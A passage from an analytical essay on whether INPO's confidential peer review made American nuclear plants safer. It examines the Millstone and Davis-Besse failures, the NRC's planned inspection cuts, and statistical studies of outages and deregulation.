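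GAO's main criticism concerned warnings to the industry. The NRC was issuing about 90 public information notices a year to alert utilities to possible safety problems. Over two years, it had dropped about 12 others because INPO had already warned the utilities privately.

One of the dropped notices followed an accident at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina in June 1989. Poor drainage caused an electrical fault, and a maintenance crew made it worse by connecting a cable in the wrong place. Two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the plant had to shut down. NRC staff decided in December that the industry needed a warning, but INPO had already sent one in September and was preparing a broader report. The utilities were better off with INPO's quicker warning, and a second one would have taught them little.

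However, the public didn't learn from the NRC that other plants might have the same weakness. Brunswick's account of the event was available, but readers would have had to work out for themselves that it could apply elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had already sent. The 2007 agreement partly met this recommendation. Under it, the NRC could take INPO's work into account, but couldn't decide against a warning solely because INPO had covered the subject.

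### Fewer inspections

In 2026 the NRC is planning to reduce its inspections of power plants. Camacho reports that the agency is cutting its oversight resources and putting more effort into licensing, at the direction of the White House. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has defended the plan by arguing that the industry has a very strong safety culture of its own. He credits INPO with making today's levels of safety possible and describes its process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

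Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that recent American policies have made nuclear regulators less independent, partly because AI companies want electricity quickly. Camacho (2025) reports in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* that the NRC has also agreed to focus on new risks when it reviews reactors that the Department of Energy has already authorised and tested. Some scientists and former regulators think this could endanger the public.

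The industry was asking the NRC to rely more on the industry's own assessments well before the current administration. *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2009), a draft guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed that utilities monitor their own safety culture, using INPO's principles and evaluations among other evidence. The NRC would keep inspecting plants but stop formally identifying "substantive crosscutting issues", broad weaknesses it inferred from a series of inspection findings. The association argued that the industry's method would give a fuller picture. NRC inspectors could read the assessments at the plant.

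The NRC doesn't see most of what INPO learns, though Nieh may well be right that INPO looks more closely than his inspectors do. The useful details are in the evaluators' field notes and in the impressions that INPO shares with the chief executive. NRC inspectors read the finished report, which NRC staff in 1991 considered too general to learn much from. If the reports are still that general, the NRC would be replacing its own evidence with a summary of INPO's.

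Morris replies that the two organisations complement each other. The NRC enforces a legal minimum, and INPO pushes plants to do better than that, relying on a frankness that people will never show a regulator with the power to fine them. This argument has considerable merit, and if INPO already examines a subject thoroughly, the NRC's inspectors might be more useful elsewhere. The 2007 agreement stated that the NRC intended to avoid inspections that duplicated INPO's evaluations, provided that INPO's programme stayed successful and the NRC could review it effectively.

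But this is a better argument for having both organisations than for shrinking one of them. If the NRC and INPO do different jobs, INPO doing its job well is no reason for the NRC to do less. If their work overlaps enough for INPO to replace some inspections, the NRC should be able to show that INPO's evaluations are as good as the inspections it is dropping. The NRC made that comparison in the early 1980s by sending its staff with INPO's teams. It could repeat the comparison and publish its conclusions, although outsiders would still have to trust its account of reports they couldn't read.

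The NRC's power to close a plant depends on having facts it can use in public. At Peach Bottom, its own investigators confirmed the reports of sleeping control-room operators. With fewer inspectors at the plants, the NRC would take longer to confirm such reports. It would also have fewer results of its own to compare with INPO's, so it would be less likely to notice if INPO had been too generous. And a chief executive who expected fewer inspections would have less reason to worry about ignoring INPO.

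The danger may be greatest at plants with good reputations, where INPO already sends smaller teams. If the NRC also cuts its inspections there, managers could let standards slip for some time before anyone outside the plant noticed.

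## Why did peer review not prevent the failures at Millstone and Davis-Besse?

By the end of March 1996, Northeast Utilities had shut all three of its reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut, and could not restart them without the NRC's permission. Six years later, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose near-accident in 1977 had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither plant had an accident, but both had declined in ways that INPO's evaluations, which began in 1980, were meant to catch.

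Peer review can fail because evaluators miss a problem, or because they find it but can't persuade the company to act, as happened at Peach Bottom. It can also fail when years of good results lead everybody to assume that a plant needs less attention. The remedy depends on the cause, because better evaluators do little good if the chief executive ignores them, and harsher sanctions are of little use when nobody has found the problem.

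### The fuel pool at Millstone

Operators replace part of a reactor's fuel every year or two. The used fuel still gives off heat, so workers move it underwater into a cooled storage pool. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast, realised that workers at Millstone's Unit 1 were moving the entire core into the pool at each refuelling, although the safety analysis behind the unit's licence assumed that they would normally move about a third. They had also sometimes started sooner after shutdown than the analysis allowed, when the fuel was hotter. Starting early shortened the outage, during which the reactor earned no revenue.

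Moving a full core isn't dangerous if the pool's cooling system can remove the heat. Galatis objected that Northeast hadn't shown that its system could do this if part of it failed, in which case the pool might boil. He argued the point inside the company for years, then petitioned the NRC in August 1995. Callan (1998) told the NRC's commissioners in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* that the agency had investigated Unit 1 in autumn 1995 and identified potential violations in how the company refuelled it.

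Other engineers at Northeast had reason to keep quiet. In November 1993 the company reorganised its nuclear engineering departments, which affected more than 100 employees. An analysis in a case file that the NRC later released concludes that the company demoted engineers who had raised safety issues, though the agency may not have formally adopted this finding. *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, a retrospective article in the local newspaper, The Day, says that Northeast punished workers who pointed out errors and rewarded those who covered them up.

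Peer review has a serious problem at a company that punishes complaints. Confidentiality keeps an engineer's complaint out of the newspapers, but INPO reports its findings to his managers, whom he may fear much more than publicity.

Much of the trouble came from efforts to save money. In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005), MacAvoy and Rosenthal report that over the ten years before the shutdown, Millstone's operating failures became more severe and regulators intervened more often, while Northeast's earnings, share price and executive pay all rose. They ask whether executives whose pay depended on containing costs had run too great a risk that regulators would close the plant. Connecticut's advisory council on nuclear energy, which held hearings on Millstone in 1996, also blamed cost cutting by senior managers, whose approach it called "ineffective and arrogant". It thought the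 NRC shared responsibility.

A utility that puts off maintenance saves money this year, but a neglected pump may not fail for another five years. That makes cost cutting hard for INPO to counter. INPO relies mainly on embarrassment, and an executive whose company's earnings are rising can be proud of them even if INPO thinks his plant is badly run.

### What INPO and the NRC knew about Millstone

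INPO's October 1992 evaluation of Millstone is one of the few that became public. Public Citizen's Critical Mass project, which had sued for INPO's reports on operating experience, obtained a batch of confidential evaluations in 1993 and wouldn't say how. The group compared INPO's findings at 56 nuclear facilities with the NRC's public assessments and concluded that the NRC had mentioned fewer than half the shortcomings INPO found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

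Two senators asked the NRC to explain the differences, one about Millstone and the other about Davis-Besse. INPO complained in a letter to the NRC that somebody had obtained the reports "surreptitiously", but it let the agency paraphrase the Millstone and Davis-Besse reports in its replies.

In January 1994, NRC chairman Ivan Selin assured Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut that the NRC was concerned about control-room professionalism and releases of liquid radioactive waste, which suggests that Lieberman had quoted INPO's findings on both. Selin said the two bodies' reports might differ because INPO listed specific faults from a single visit, whereas the NRC's assessment summarised 12 to 24 months of inspections. That is a reasonable explanation for a missing detail, but it is less reassuring given that the plant was shut two years later.

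The NRC knew, however, that Millstone's performance was getting worse, and it set up a special panel in May 1992 for that reason. On 3 June its top staff official wrote to every member of Northeast's board of trustees that he would have reservations about the company's improvement programme until it could show that the programme worked. The trustees told William Ellis, the chairman and chief executive who ran the programme, to write the reply. The NRC's files contain his reply and a list of the panel's papers, including one from September 1995 about where to concentrate the next six months of inspections.

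This letter had much less effect than INPO's letter to the directors in the Peach Bottom case, even though this one came from a regulator that could close the plant. The obvious difference is that Peach Bottom was already shut down, while Millstone's reactors were still allowed to run. Millstone's trustees could therefore treat the letter as one more complaint to answer.

The evidence from Millstone suggests mainly that reviewers found problems but failed to persuade the company to fix them. This evidence is stronger for the NRC than for INPO, because the 1992 evaluation records what INPO found but not how hard it pressed the company afterwards. The way the plant moved fuel into its fuel pool may be an exception, because it isn't clear whether INPO's evaluators ever noticed the practice. They could easily have missed it, since they watch how well people do their jobs, and a crew could move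 fuel skilfully while breaking an assumption in the plant's licence. Finding the problem required comparing the work with the paperwork, as Galatis did.

### Closing and repairing Millstone

Accounts differ on who closed the plant. The Day says the NRC shut Unit 1, but an NRC staff paper says Northeast shut it on 4 November 1995 for a planned refuelling. Another document in the NRC's files describes the shutdowns of Unit 2 in February 1996 and Unit 3 in March as voluntary. That description understates the pressure on the company, since investigators had by then widened their inquiries to the whole site and the company needed formal permission to restart.

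Publicity helped to harden the NRC's attitude. *Time* put Galatis's story on its cover in March 1996, and a year later its reporter Eric Pooley credited the magazine with shaking up the agency, though he had an interest in saying so. *Statement of David Lochbaum*, Senate testimony by a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the NRC's inspector general also found that the agency had failed in its responsibilities to Millstone's workers and the people of Connecticut.

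In the autumn of 1996, Northeast brought in Bruce Kenyon to run its nuclear division. Pooley reports in *Nuclear Safety Fallout* that Kenyon publicly told the NRC he had found something "close to a dysfunctional organization". Kenyon then borrowed managers from other companies, a practice INPO had long encouraged, but he did so on an unusual scale. At each reactor, an outside team temporarily took over key management functions. Marty Bowling of Virginia Power led the recovery of Unit 2 with the full authority of a Northeast officer. PECO Energy, which had let its own Peach Bottom plant decline when it was called Philadelphia Electric, led the recovery of Unit 3.

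Bowling told Nuclear Engineering International that the root cause was "ineffective leadership", and that the company also had to repair the damage its leaders had done, including to the way it handled staff safety concerns. Unit 3 didn't restart until the summer of 1998. Northeast decided that Unit 1 wasn't worth repairing and closed it permanently.

Peers were very good at fixing Millstone once Northeast let them. They could have offered the same help in 1992, but the company didn't accept it on this scale until it had lost the use of all three reactors.

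### How acid ate through the lid at Davis-Besse

The lid of a pressurised-water reactor, called the vessel head, is a heavy steel dome. The mechanisms that move the control rods pass through it inside metal tubes called nozzles. At Davis-Besse the nozzles were made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists general corrosion but can crack under stress in hot reactor water. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water that leaks through a cracked nozzle flashes into steam and leaves the acid behind.

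Boric acid does little harm to steel as dry crystals but can be very destructive when wet. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes tests in which boric acid solutions corroded carbon steel at up to about four inches (10 cm) a year. Leaks too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly could cause such corrosion.

On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing cracked nozzles in the reactor vessel head during a refuelling outage. As they withdrew the cutting machine from nozzle 3, the nozzle tipped to one side. They found a cavity in the steel that should have held it in place, covering 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 square centimetres), about the size of a postcard. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches (17 cm) of carbon steel to the stainless-steel lining on the inside of the head. The lining had held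 back the reactor's full operating pressure, which its designers had never intended it to do.

An Energy Department summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, says the workers found the cavity by chance. If the lining had burst, coolant would have escaped through the hole, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems and crew, as Three Mile Island had. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since that accident.

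At four inches a year, the acid would have needed about 20 months to get through the head. The real process may have been slower or more uneven, and the NRC accepted that nobody could reconstruct the exact corrosion rate or sequence of events. But the corrosion almost certainly lasted long enough for somebody to notice it.

### Why nobody looked under the deposits

The industry had many warnings before Davis-Besse. American plants had been reporting boric acid damage for more than 30 years and leaks from Alloy 600 nozzles for more than 15. In 1991, a cracked nozzle was found in the vessel head of Bugey 3, a French reactor. Two years later, the associations of American plant owners considered whether a nozzle leak could corrode the head, and concluded that workers would find the leak on their regular inspection rounds long before it became dangerous. The NRC broadly agreed, though it encouraged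 the industry to develop better ways of detecting leaks. No American plant installed a system designed for this purpose. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that about a dozen European and Canadian plants had been using one for a decade.

The argument about inspection rounds depended on workers being able to recognise a leak. At reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, including Davis-Besse, joints above the reactor head also leaked, and boric acid collected on top of the head. The NRC and the industry knew that these deposits could hide signs of a cracked nozzle, but they expected the crystals to be dry and so didn't treat them as a significant safety problem. Deposits were still on the head in April 2000, during the last refuelling before the discovery. At least two earlier boric acid leaks at Davis-Besse had corroded steel much more than predicted.

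The task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and blamed the NRC, the plant's operator and the industry for failing to follow up what they knew from other plants. Most of the facts were available, which had not been true after the 1977 incident, but nobody reconsidered the reassuring conclusion reached in 1993. A visiting engineer from another utility would probably have seen white deposits at his own plant too, and his association would have told him that they were mostly harmless.

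### The delayed inspection

In the spring of 2001, workers at Oconee, a South Carolina plant with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, found cracks running around several nozzles instead of along them. Such cracks are more dangerous because a nozzle that cracks all the way round can break off. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, cracks of one kind or the other had turned up at every other Babcock & Wilcox reactor.

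Davis-Besse's operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), wanted to wait until its refuelling outage the following spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but after receiving more information from the company it let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. FENOC had to take extra precautions in the meantime and examine every nozzle. The anti-nuclear group NIRS (2002) dismissed this as a small concession, since the company had moved its outage forward by only six weeks. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the NRC's inspector general later concluded that the staff had agreed largely because of what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, but the agency's chairman strongly disputed this finding.

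An inspection in December would probably have found most of the same damage, but because of the delay the plant ran for several more weeks without anyone knowing that only the lining was holding the pressure.

The delay raises the question of how well peer pressure worked. By November 2001, Davis-Besse lagged behind its sister plants, which had already looked for cracks and found them. Their owners would all have suffered if Davis-Besse's reactor had lost its coolant, so they had good reason to tell FENOC to inspect at once. INPO may have said so in private, but only the NRC's draft order is known to have moved the inspection date.

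### What INPO saw at Davis-Besse

INPO evaluated Davis-Besse in January 1993, and the review that the NRC sent to Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio describes the five findings in unusual detail. In simulator exercises, shift supervisors bypassed their assistants and crews communicated poorly. The plant reported equipment failures to INPO's database late and left some out. It couldn't be sure how accurately it measured workers' radiation doses. Many radiation technicians didn't know the lessons of past overexposures at other plants, and the plant qualified workers for radiation areas without properly testing their skills.

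INPO didn't think any of these was serious enough to mention in the executive summary, which listed only strengths. The NRC's assessment rated the plant's operations good, despite an incident in which staff performed steps out of order and mistakenly sent about 13,500 gallons of reactor coolant to a storage tank. The NRC told Metzenbaum that the two bodies substantially agreed about Davis-Besse.

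Two of the 1993 findings look relevant in hindsight. A plant had been slow to tell others about its failures, and technicians had not learned from failures elsewhere. In 2002 the task force found that Davis-Besse had not used its programme for reviewing operating experience effectively. The 1993 findings can hardly be called a warning, though, because they were nine years old by then and concerned different equipment and staff.

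INPO hasn't published its later ratings of Davis-Besse, so its evaluators may have become more worried by 2002. But if INPO knew how bad things were, it didn't get them corrected. The simpler explanation is that INPO, like everybody else, failed to detect the problem.

The causes that the operator identified were well within INPO's remit, though INPO could reasonably say that its evaluators aren't there to test steel for corrosion. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (August 2002) listed failures of management oversight, technical rigour, compliance with the plant's own programmes and the system for correcting faults, all of which INPO's teams examine. An evaluator who knew nothing about boric acid might still have asked why the plant had left deposits on its reactor after a refuelling outage.

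INPO's own explanation was blunter. In November 2002 somebody leaked its confidential report on the incident to *The New York Times*. According to Schaefer, INPO told utilities that Davis-Besse had put production ahead of safety and that the same problem might exist elsewhere in the industry. INPO's spokesman wouldn't discuss the details. INPO criticized the operator in the report, but it is much less clear whether it examined its own evaluations as critically.

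### After good results

The NRC lost vigilance at Davis-Besse partly because the plant had looked so good. According to testimony at a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, NRC inspectors had given the plant "green" findings, the best available, in every area before workers found the hole in March 2002. The next month, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment of the previous year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), the agency had judged Davis-Besse among the country's top performers.

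David Lochbaum told Schaefer that the NRC had admitted paying the plant little attention for several years because others needed more. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of inspectors, but a plant that gets fewer inspections because of its good marks can keep those marks because fewer inspections find fewer faults.

There is little evidence that INPO relaxed in the same way. A summary that lists only strengths may mean that the evaluators were too easily pleased, or just that the plant was well run in 1993. But Davis-Besse should make INPO cautious about its current practice of sending smaller teams to plants that are doing well. INPO also shouldn't be much reassured when the NRC agrees with its judgement of a plant. The two bodies agreed in 1993, and if they share the same assumptions, a second opinion adds little.

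The plant stayed shut for about two years while FENOC replaced the head and dealt with other safety problems. The company also went to arbitration with NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer, over the damage. In a 2007 letter to the NRC about reports that its contractors had written for the case, FENOC reaffirmed its responsibility for the "mistakes and omissions" that had led to the hole.

### INPO's work on safety culture

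INPO concluded that it needed to pay more attention to how people at a plant think about safety. Its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, issued in November 2004, lists Davis-Besse among the events that prompted it. INPO defines safety culture as the values and behaviour, modelled by leaders and absorbed by everyone else, that make nuclear safety "the overriding priority".

An advisory group of 17 people helped write the principles. Most were current or retired managers from nuclear operators, including one from another FENOC plant. Joseph Callan, who had run the NRC's staff during Millstone's recovery, was also a member.

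The eight principles cover personal responsibility, leadership, trust, decision-making, respect for the special hazards of nuclear technology, a questioning attitude, learning and constant scrutiny. These are broad, but INPO lists more specific behaviour under each, and some of it applies directly to the two plants. Staff should be able to raise concerns without fear of retribution, and senior managers' bonuses should favour long-term performance and safety. Northeast failed on the first and, if MacAvoy and Rosenthal are right to suspect its pay schemes, on the second. INPO also expects managers to know the difference between a choice that is "allowable" and one that is prudent. The NRC allowed FENOC to keep Davis-Besse running until February 2002, but that did not necessarily make the choice prudent.

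INPO is less convincing on money. It describes safety, production and cost control as "quite complementary" goals for a plant that takes a long-term view. They may be complementary over 20 years, but Northeast's profits rose for a decade while its plant got worse, which is long enough for an executive to retire before the decline hurts profits.

INPO backed the principles with regular checks. In its 2002 report on Davis-Besse, it told plants to assess periodically whether production pressures were compromising safety. By 2009, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's draft guideline, plants had to assess their own safety culture every two years. INPO also examined safety culture during its evaluations, usually in the years between, so most plants had some kind of culture assessment almost every year.

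It is hard to tell whether any of this made plants safer. The number of assessments shows only that the industry took the subject seriously. INPO acknowledged that nobody can measure culture directly and that judging it is partly subjective. Self-assessments are also likely to be least reliable where the culture is worst, because staff who expect punishment for speaking up have little reason to answer a survey honestly. The industry's method includes some outside assessors, which should help, but INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether its judgements of culture predict trouble.

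The response to the corrosion itself is easier to check. The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC says it introduced new inspection requirements for parts prone to cracking. After these inspections, many plants replaced their vessel heads with ones made with more crack-resistant alloys.

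## Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

American nuclear plants run much more reliably than they did when the utilities founded INPO. In the early 1980s the typical capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum output that it delivers, was 63 per cent. A trade article, Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, puts the average at about 90 per cent for the decade to 2010. INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 national report gives a median above 93 per cent at the end of 2024, though its measure is slightly more generous because it excludes losses outside the managers' control.

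The best figures on shutdowns come from *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). The paper covers the years 1976 to 1991 and includes all 47 American plants of more than 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976. The rates below are calculated from its counts of outages and average running times.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned outages per plant per year | 7.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
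| Unplanned outages that began with a scram, per plant per year | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Average run between shutdowns, in days | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Approximate share of the time spent running | 75% | 66% | 67% |

Unplanned scrams fell by about two-thirds, partly because the plants spent more time shut down, when they couldn't scram. INPO's figure of six automatic scrams a year for a typical plant in the early 1980s is higher than the one in the table, perhaps because it includes new plants, which tend to have more scrams in their first year.

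More recently, the industry had two years of record-low scram rates before scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO traced the increase to equipment such as feedwater systems, turbine generators and main transformers. Collective radiation dose, the total received by all workers, was close to its record low at the end of 2024.

INPO also wants to halve "consequential events" from their 2021 level. In January 2025 it said this was "proving to be challenging", though Place later gave a more positive account of the industry's progress.

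### What the figures can't measure

Scrams have the closest connection to accidents. A scram at high power puts equipment under severe mechanical and thermal stress, which can cause a second failure on top of whatever triggered the shutdown. It also relies on safety systems that occasionally don't work. But a meltdown requires several failures in a row, and the scram rate measures only how often such a sequence might begin, not whether the emergency pumps would start or the crew would understand what was happening.

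Before the accident, Three Mile Island Unit 1, the twin of the reactor that melted down, had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage among all 47 plants, at a quarter of the average. It had the same valve flaw as its twin, but the flaw hadn't caused many shutdowns.

Millstone Units 1 and 2 also had a significantly lower outage risk in 1986–91 than before 1980, yet by 1992 the NRC was seriously worried about the plant.

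The other measures are even less directly related to the risk of a meltdown. Radiation dose shows how well a plant protects its workers during routine jobs, but a plant can also reduce it by putting off inspections near the reactor. Capacity factor measures output, so every day Davis-Besse ran with a hole in its reactor's lid raised its score. Counts of significant events are more closely related to meltdown risk, but they depend on what staff notice and report, and on how INPO or the NRC defines "significant".

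### Forty-five years without a meltdown

The United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO's founding, as Camacho points out. There have been near misses, including Davis-Besse. Meltdowns are so rare that even a long record without one leaves a lot of uncertainty about how safe the plants are.

The country had roughly 100 reactors for 45 years, or about 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor has the same small chance *r* of a meltdown every year, and accidents are independent, the chance of seeing none in that time is about e^(−4,500*r*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/4,500, or one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years. This is the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the accident rate, and for 100 reactors it would mean a meltdown every 15 years on average, which few people would call safe.

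The accident record is also a poor test of improvement, because the plants could have become ten times safer without it showing a difference. If the true accident rate were one in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of a clean record would be 64 per cent. At one in 100,000, it would be 96 per cent.

The fact that the one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, came before INPO and none came after is weak evidence that INPO made plants safer. The utilities created INPO because of that meltdown, and any industry that sets up a safety body after its first big accident will have one accident before and, at least for a while, none after.

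### What else changed after 1979

The NRC changed at the same time as the industry. In 1980 it introduced an action plan that emphasised better control rooms and more training. It inspected plants more, demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events and, in the late 1980s, kept several badly run plants shut for years. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, finds that new regulatory requirements began to multiply in about 1970, well before INPO existed.

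The NRC also did some of INPO's most distinctive work. After the accident, both organisations set out to improve the sharing of operating experience, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*. Both also pushed for better training, and the utilities spent heavily on it. David and colleagues report that the industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The number of training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, while the number of operating plants grew by only 66 per cent. Crews that had practised on a good simulator were presumably safer, but it's impossible to say how much of that improvement was due to INPO.

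Plants also got better instruments, and their staff gained experience. Some of the rise in output had nothing to do with how well operators ran their reactors. Devanney, who admires INPO much more than he does the NRC, attributes much of the 1980s increase in capacity factors to growing demand for electricity, which caught up with an oversupply of power stations.

Finally, the averages improve when bad plants close. Studying a fixed group of plants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama had the fourth-highest outage risk of the 47 before 1980, but it didn't run between 1986 and 1991, so it has no risk estimate for those years.

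Researchers cannot separate these causes in the usual way, by comparing INPO's members with similar plants outside it, because by the end of 1980 every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined. The available studies compare plants before and after the accident, or members with other members.

### The study of unplanned outages

David and colleagues wanted to know whether a running plant had become less likely to shut down unexpectedly. They had data on 5,349 operating spells, each lasting from one shutdown to the next. They used a proportional hazards model, a statistical method that medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. Simplified slightly, it is:

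h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)

Here h(t) is the risk of an unplanned outage at a given moment for a plant that has run for t days without one. The baseline h₀(t) is the same for all the plants. Earlier research had found that the risk drops quickly in the first days after a restart, stays fairly level and then rises again if the run is very long. The term bx adjusts for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year. The remaining term, a, is a separate number for each plant in each of the three periods. If a run ended in a planned shutdown, the model treats it as one that ended before any failure could be observed.

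The average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91. The fall was significant at 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant got significantly worse.

Most of the improvement came from the worst plants. Of the 15 with the highest risk before 1980, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Palisades in Michigan began with more than twice the average risk and ended slightly below the initial average. One would expect this pattern if INPO were responsible, because it pays most attention to the weakest plants, but the NRC also concentrated on them.

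One other possible explanation is that the staff learned from experience. But plants usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas these plants improved faster after 1985, when most were in or near their second decade. Reforms that took several years to carry out would fit this timing better.

The other explanation is regression to the mean. A plant that has had an unusually bad few years will tend to do better afterwards, even if nobody does anything. The paper argues that this is implausible, because the best plants should then have got worse, and they didn't. This is reasonable but not decisive, because if all the plants were improving, worse luck could have hidden a small improvement at the best ones.

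The paper also found that reactors on the same site, run by the same utility, had very similar records. In ten of the 11 groups of reactors like this, there was no significant difference between the reactors, whereas plants of similar size, age and make could have very different records under different utilities. Reactors on the same site are usually built to the same design at about the same time, so management isn't the only possible explanation. But the finding supports INPO's decision to examine both the equipment and how utilities run their plants.

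The study doesn't try to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, and by its own account it can't definitively establish how much the reforms achieved. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment in stricter NRC regulation and finds fewer forced outages and much lower profits afterward. But INPO opened the same year as the accident, so an economist could use almost the same before-and-after comparison to credit INPO instead.

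### What happened when utilities sold their plants

From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets. Utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers, which sold the electricity at market prices. This gave researchers two groups of plants to compare, but INPO evaluated both.

*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Davis and Wolfram, NBER 2011; 2012) used 40 years of data on individual reactors and found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because outages were shorter. By the time of the study, the three largest companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity.

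Economic incentives are a simple explanation. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) points out that a utility with regulated prices earns its profit on the money it has prudently invested, so it may not gain much by running a plant more efficiently. But a company that sells power on the market loses money every day its reactor is off.

A shorter outage could mean better planning or skipped maintenance. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested the second possibility with several measures of safety. She used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change at plants that weren't sold from the change at plants that were. If incidents fell by three a year at the sold plants and by two at the others, for example, the method would attribute a fall of one a year to the sale.

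Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation. Her summary for a wider audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), is more cautious, as its title suggests. She argues that managers in a competitive market have their own reasons to avoid safety incidents. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is uncertain because the sales depended on which states deregulated.

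INPO may still have made plants safer, because the subtraction would remove any effect that was the same at every plant. It may also have helped the new owners, who could use its data and visiting experts to copy the best plants. But the results show that money and ownership led to improvements that INPO had not achieved on its own. After almost two decades of membership, under constant pressure to pursue excellence, the plants could still improve by 10 per cent.

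### The MIT model

One piece of research is specifically about INPO, a 1998 master's thesis by Khan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology titled *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. Camacho reports that the thesis showed that INPO's efforts led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

Khan built a computer simulation of how information moves between INPO and the industry, and connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. The simulation is useful for working out how INPO might help. For example, a warning about a faulty pump could lead other plants to repair theirs early, which would prevent some shutdowns and leave staff more time for maintenance. But the modeler has to choose how strongly each step affects the next. If the model assumes that plants learn from INPO's information, it will show that INPO improves their performance, so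 we can't use it to find out what would have happened at real plants without INPO.

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

INPO's supporters can point to the timing and pattern of the improvement. INPO started rating plants in 1983, and outage risk fell fastest after 1985, especially at the plants that most needed to improve. INPO was also right about the management at Peach Bottom.

INPO's work on main generators, the machines that turn a plant's steam power into electricity, provides some further evidence. According to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, serious generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, and scrams caused by generator problems rose from about two a year across the industry to about five. INPO began sending specialist teams to plants in 2004. It stopped when performance improved, then resumed its monitoring in 2016 after the generators' excitation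 and cooling systems became less reliable. This sequence is about as close as the public record gets to an experiment in which INPO's involvement is withdrawn and then restored.

It isn't a very good experiment, because the numbers are small and INPO is describing its own success. INPO also tends to step in after a bad run, when the figures would often improve anyway. The same problem affects INPO's claims that its reports to members reversed bad trends in engineering and operations.

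A sceptic could accept that plants improved enormously and still think INPO had little to do with it. The NRC was tightening its rules and closing bad plants, and utilities had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million. David and colleagues estimate that the 27 plants that improved significantly together saved $48 million a year on replacement power. Peach Bottom got far more of INPO's attention than most plants, but outage risk did not fall significantly at either of its reactors between 1976–79 and 1986–91.

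Shutdowns were expensive before the accident too, and utilities still tolerated many of them, which weakens the financial argument for the 1980s. Utilities may not have known how to prevent shutdowns, or regulated prices may have protected them from much of the cost. INPO could help with the first problem by showing a utility what better plants did differently. The NRC is a stronger rival explanation, because it changed so much at the same time and had powers that INPO lacked.

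Devanney, at the other extreme, claims that plants would run no worse if the NRC disappeared tomorrow, because INPO wouldn't allow it. Peach Bottom is a strong counterexample, since INPO's worst rating didn't force out the plant's leaders.

INPO probably made nuclear plants safer, especially the badly run ones in the 1980s, but nobody can say by how much. INPO could help answer this by releasing its ratings from that decade, now that most of the executives involved have retired. Researchers could then compare plants with similar outage records and NRC assessments but different INPO ratings. If the plants with worse ratings later improved more, that would be much better evidence that INPO's pressure worked than anything now available.

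## Why would a shared fate lead companies to police each other?

According to a newsletter from the industry's trade association, NEI (1999), William Lee of Duke Power later said Three Mile Island had made the utilities realise that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us". Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other*, and the idea has become a common explanation for INPO's success. But a company that stands to lose from another company's accident won't necessarily try to prevent it. The utilities had been vulnerable to each other's accidents for years before 1979, yet Metropolitan Edison still trained its crews badly.

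### The argument

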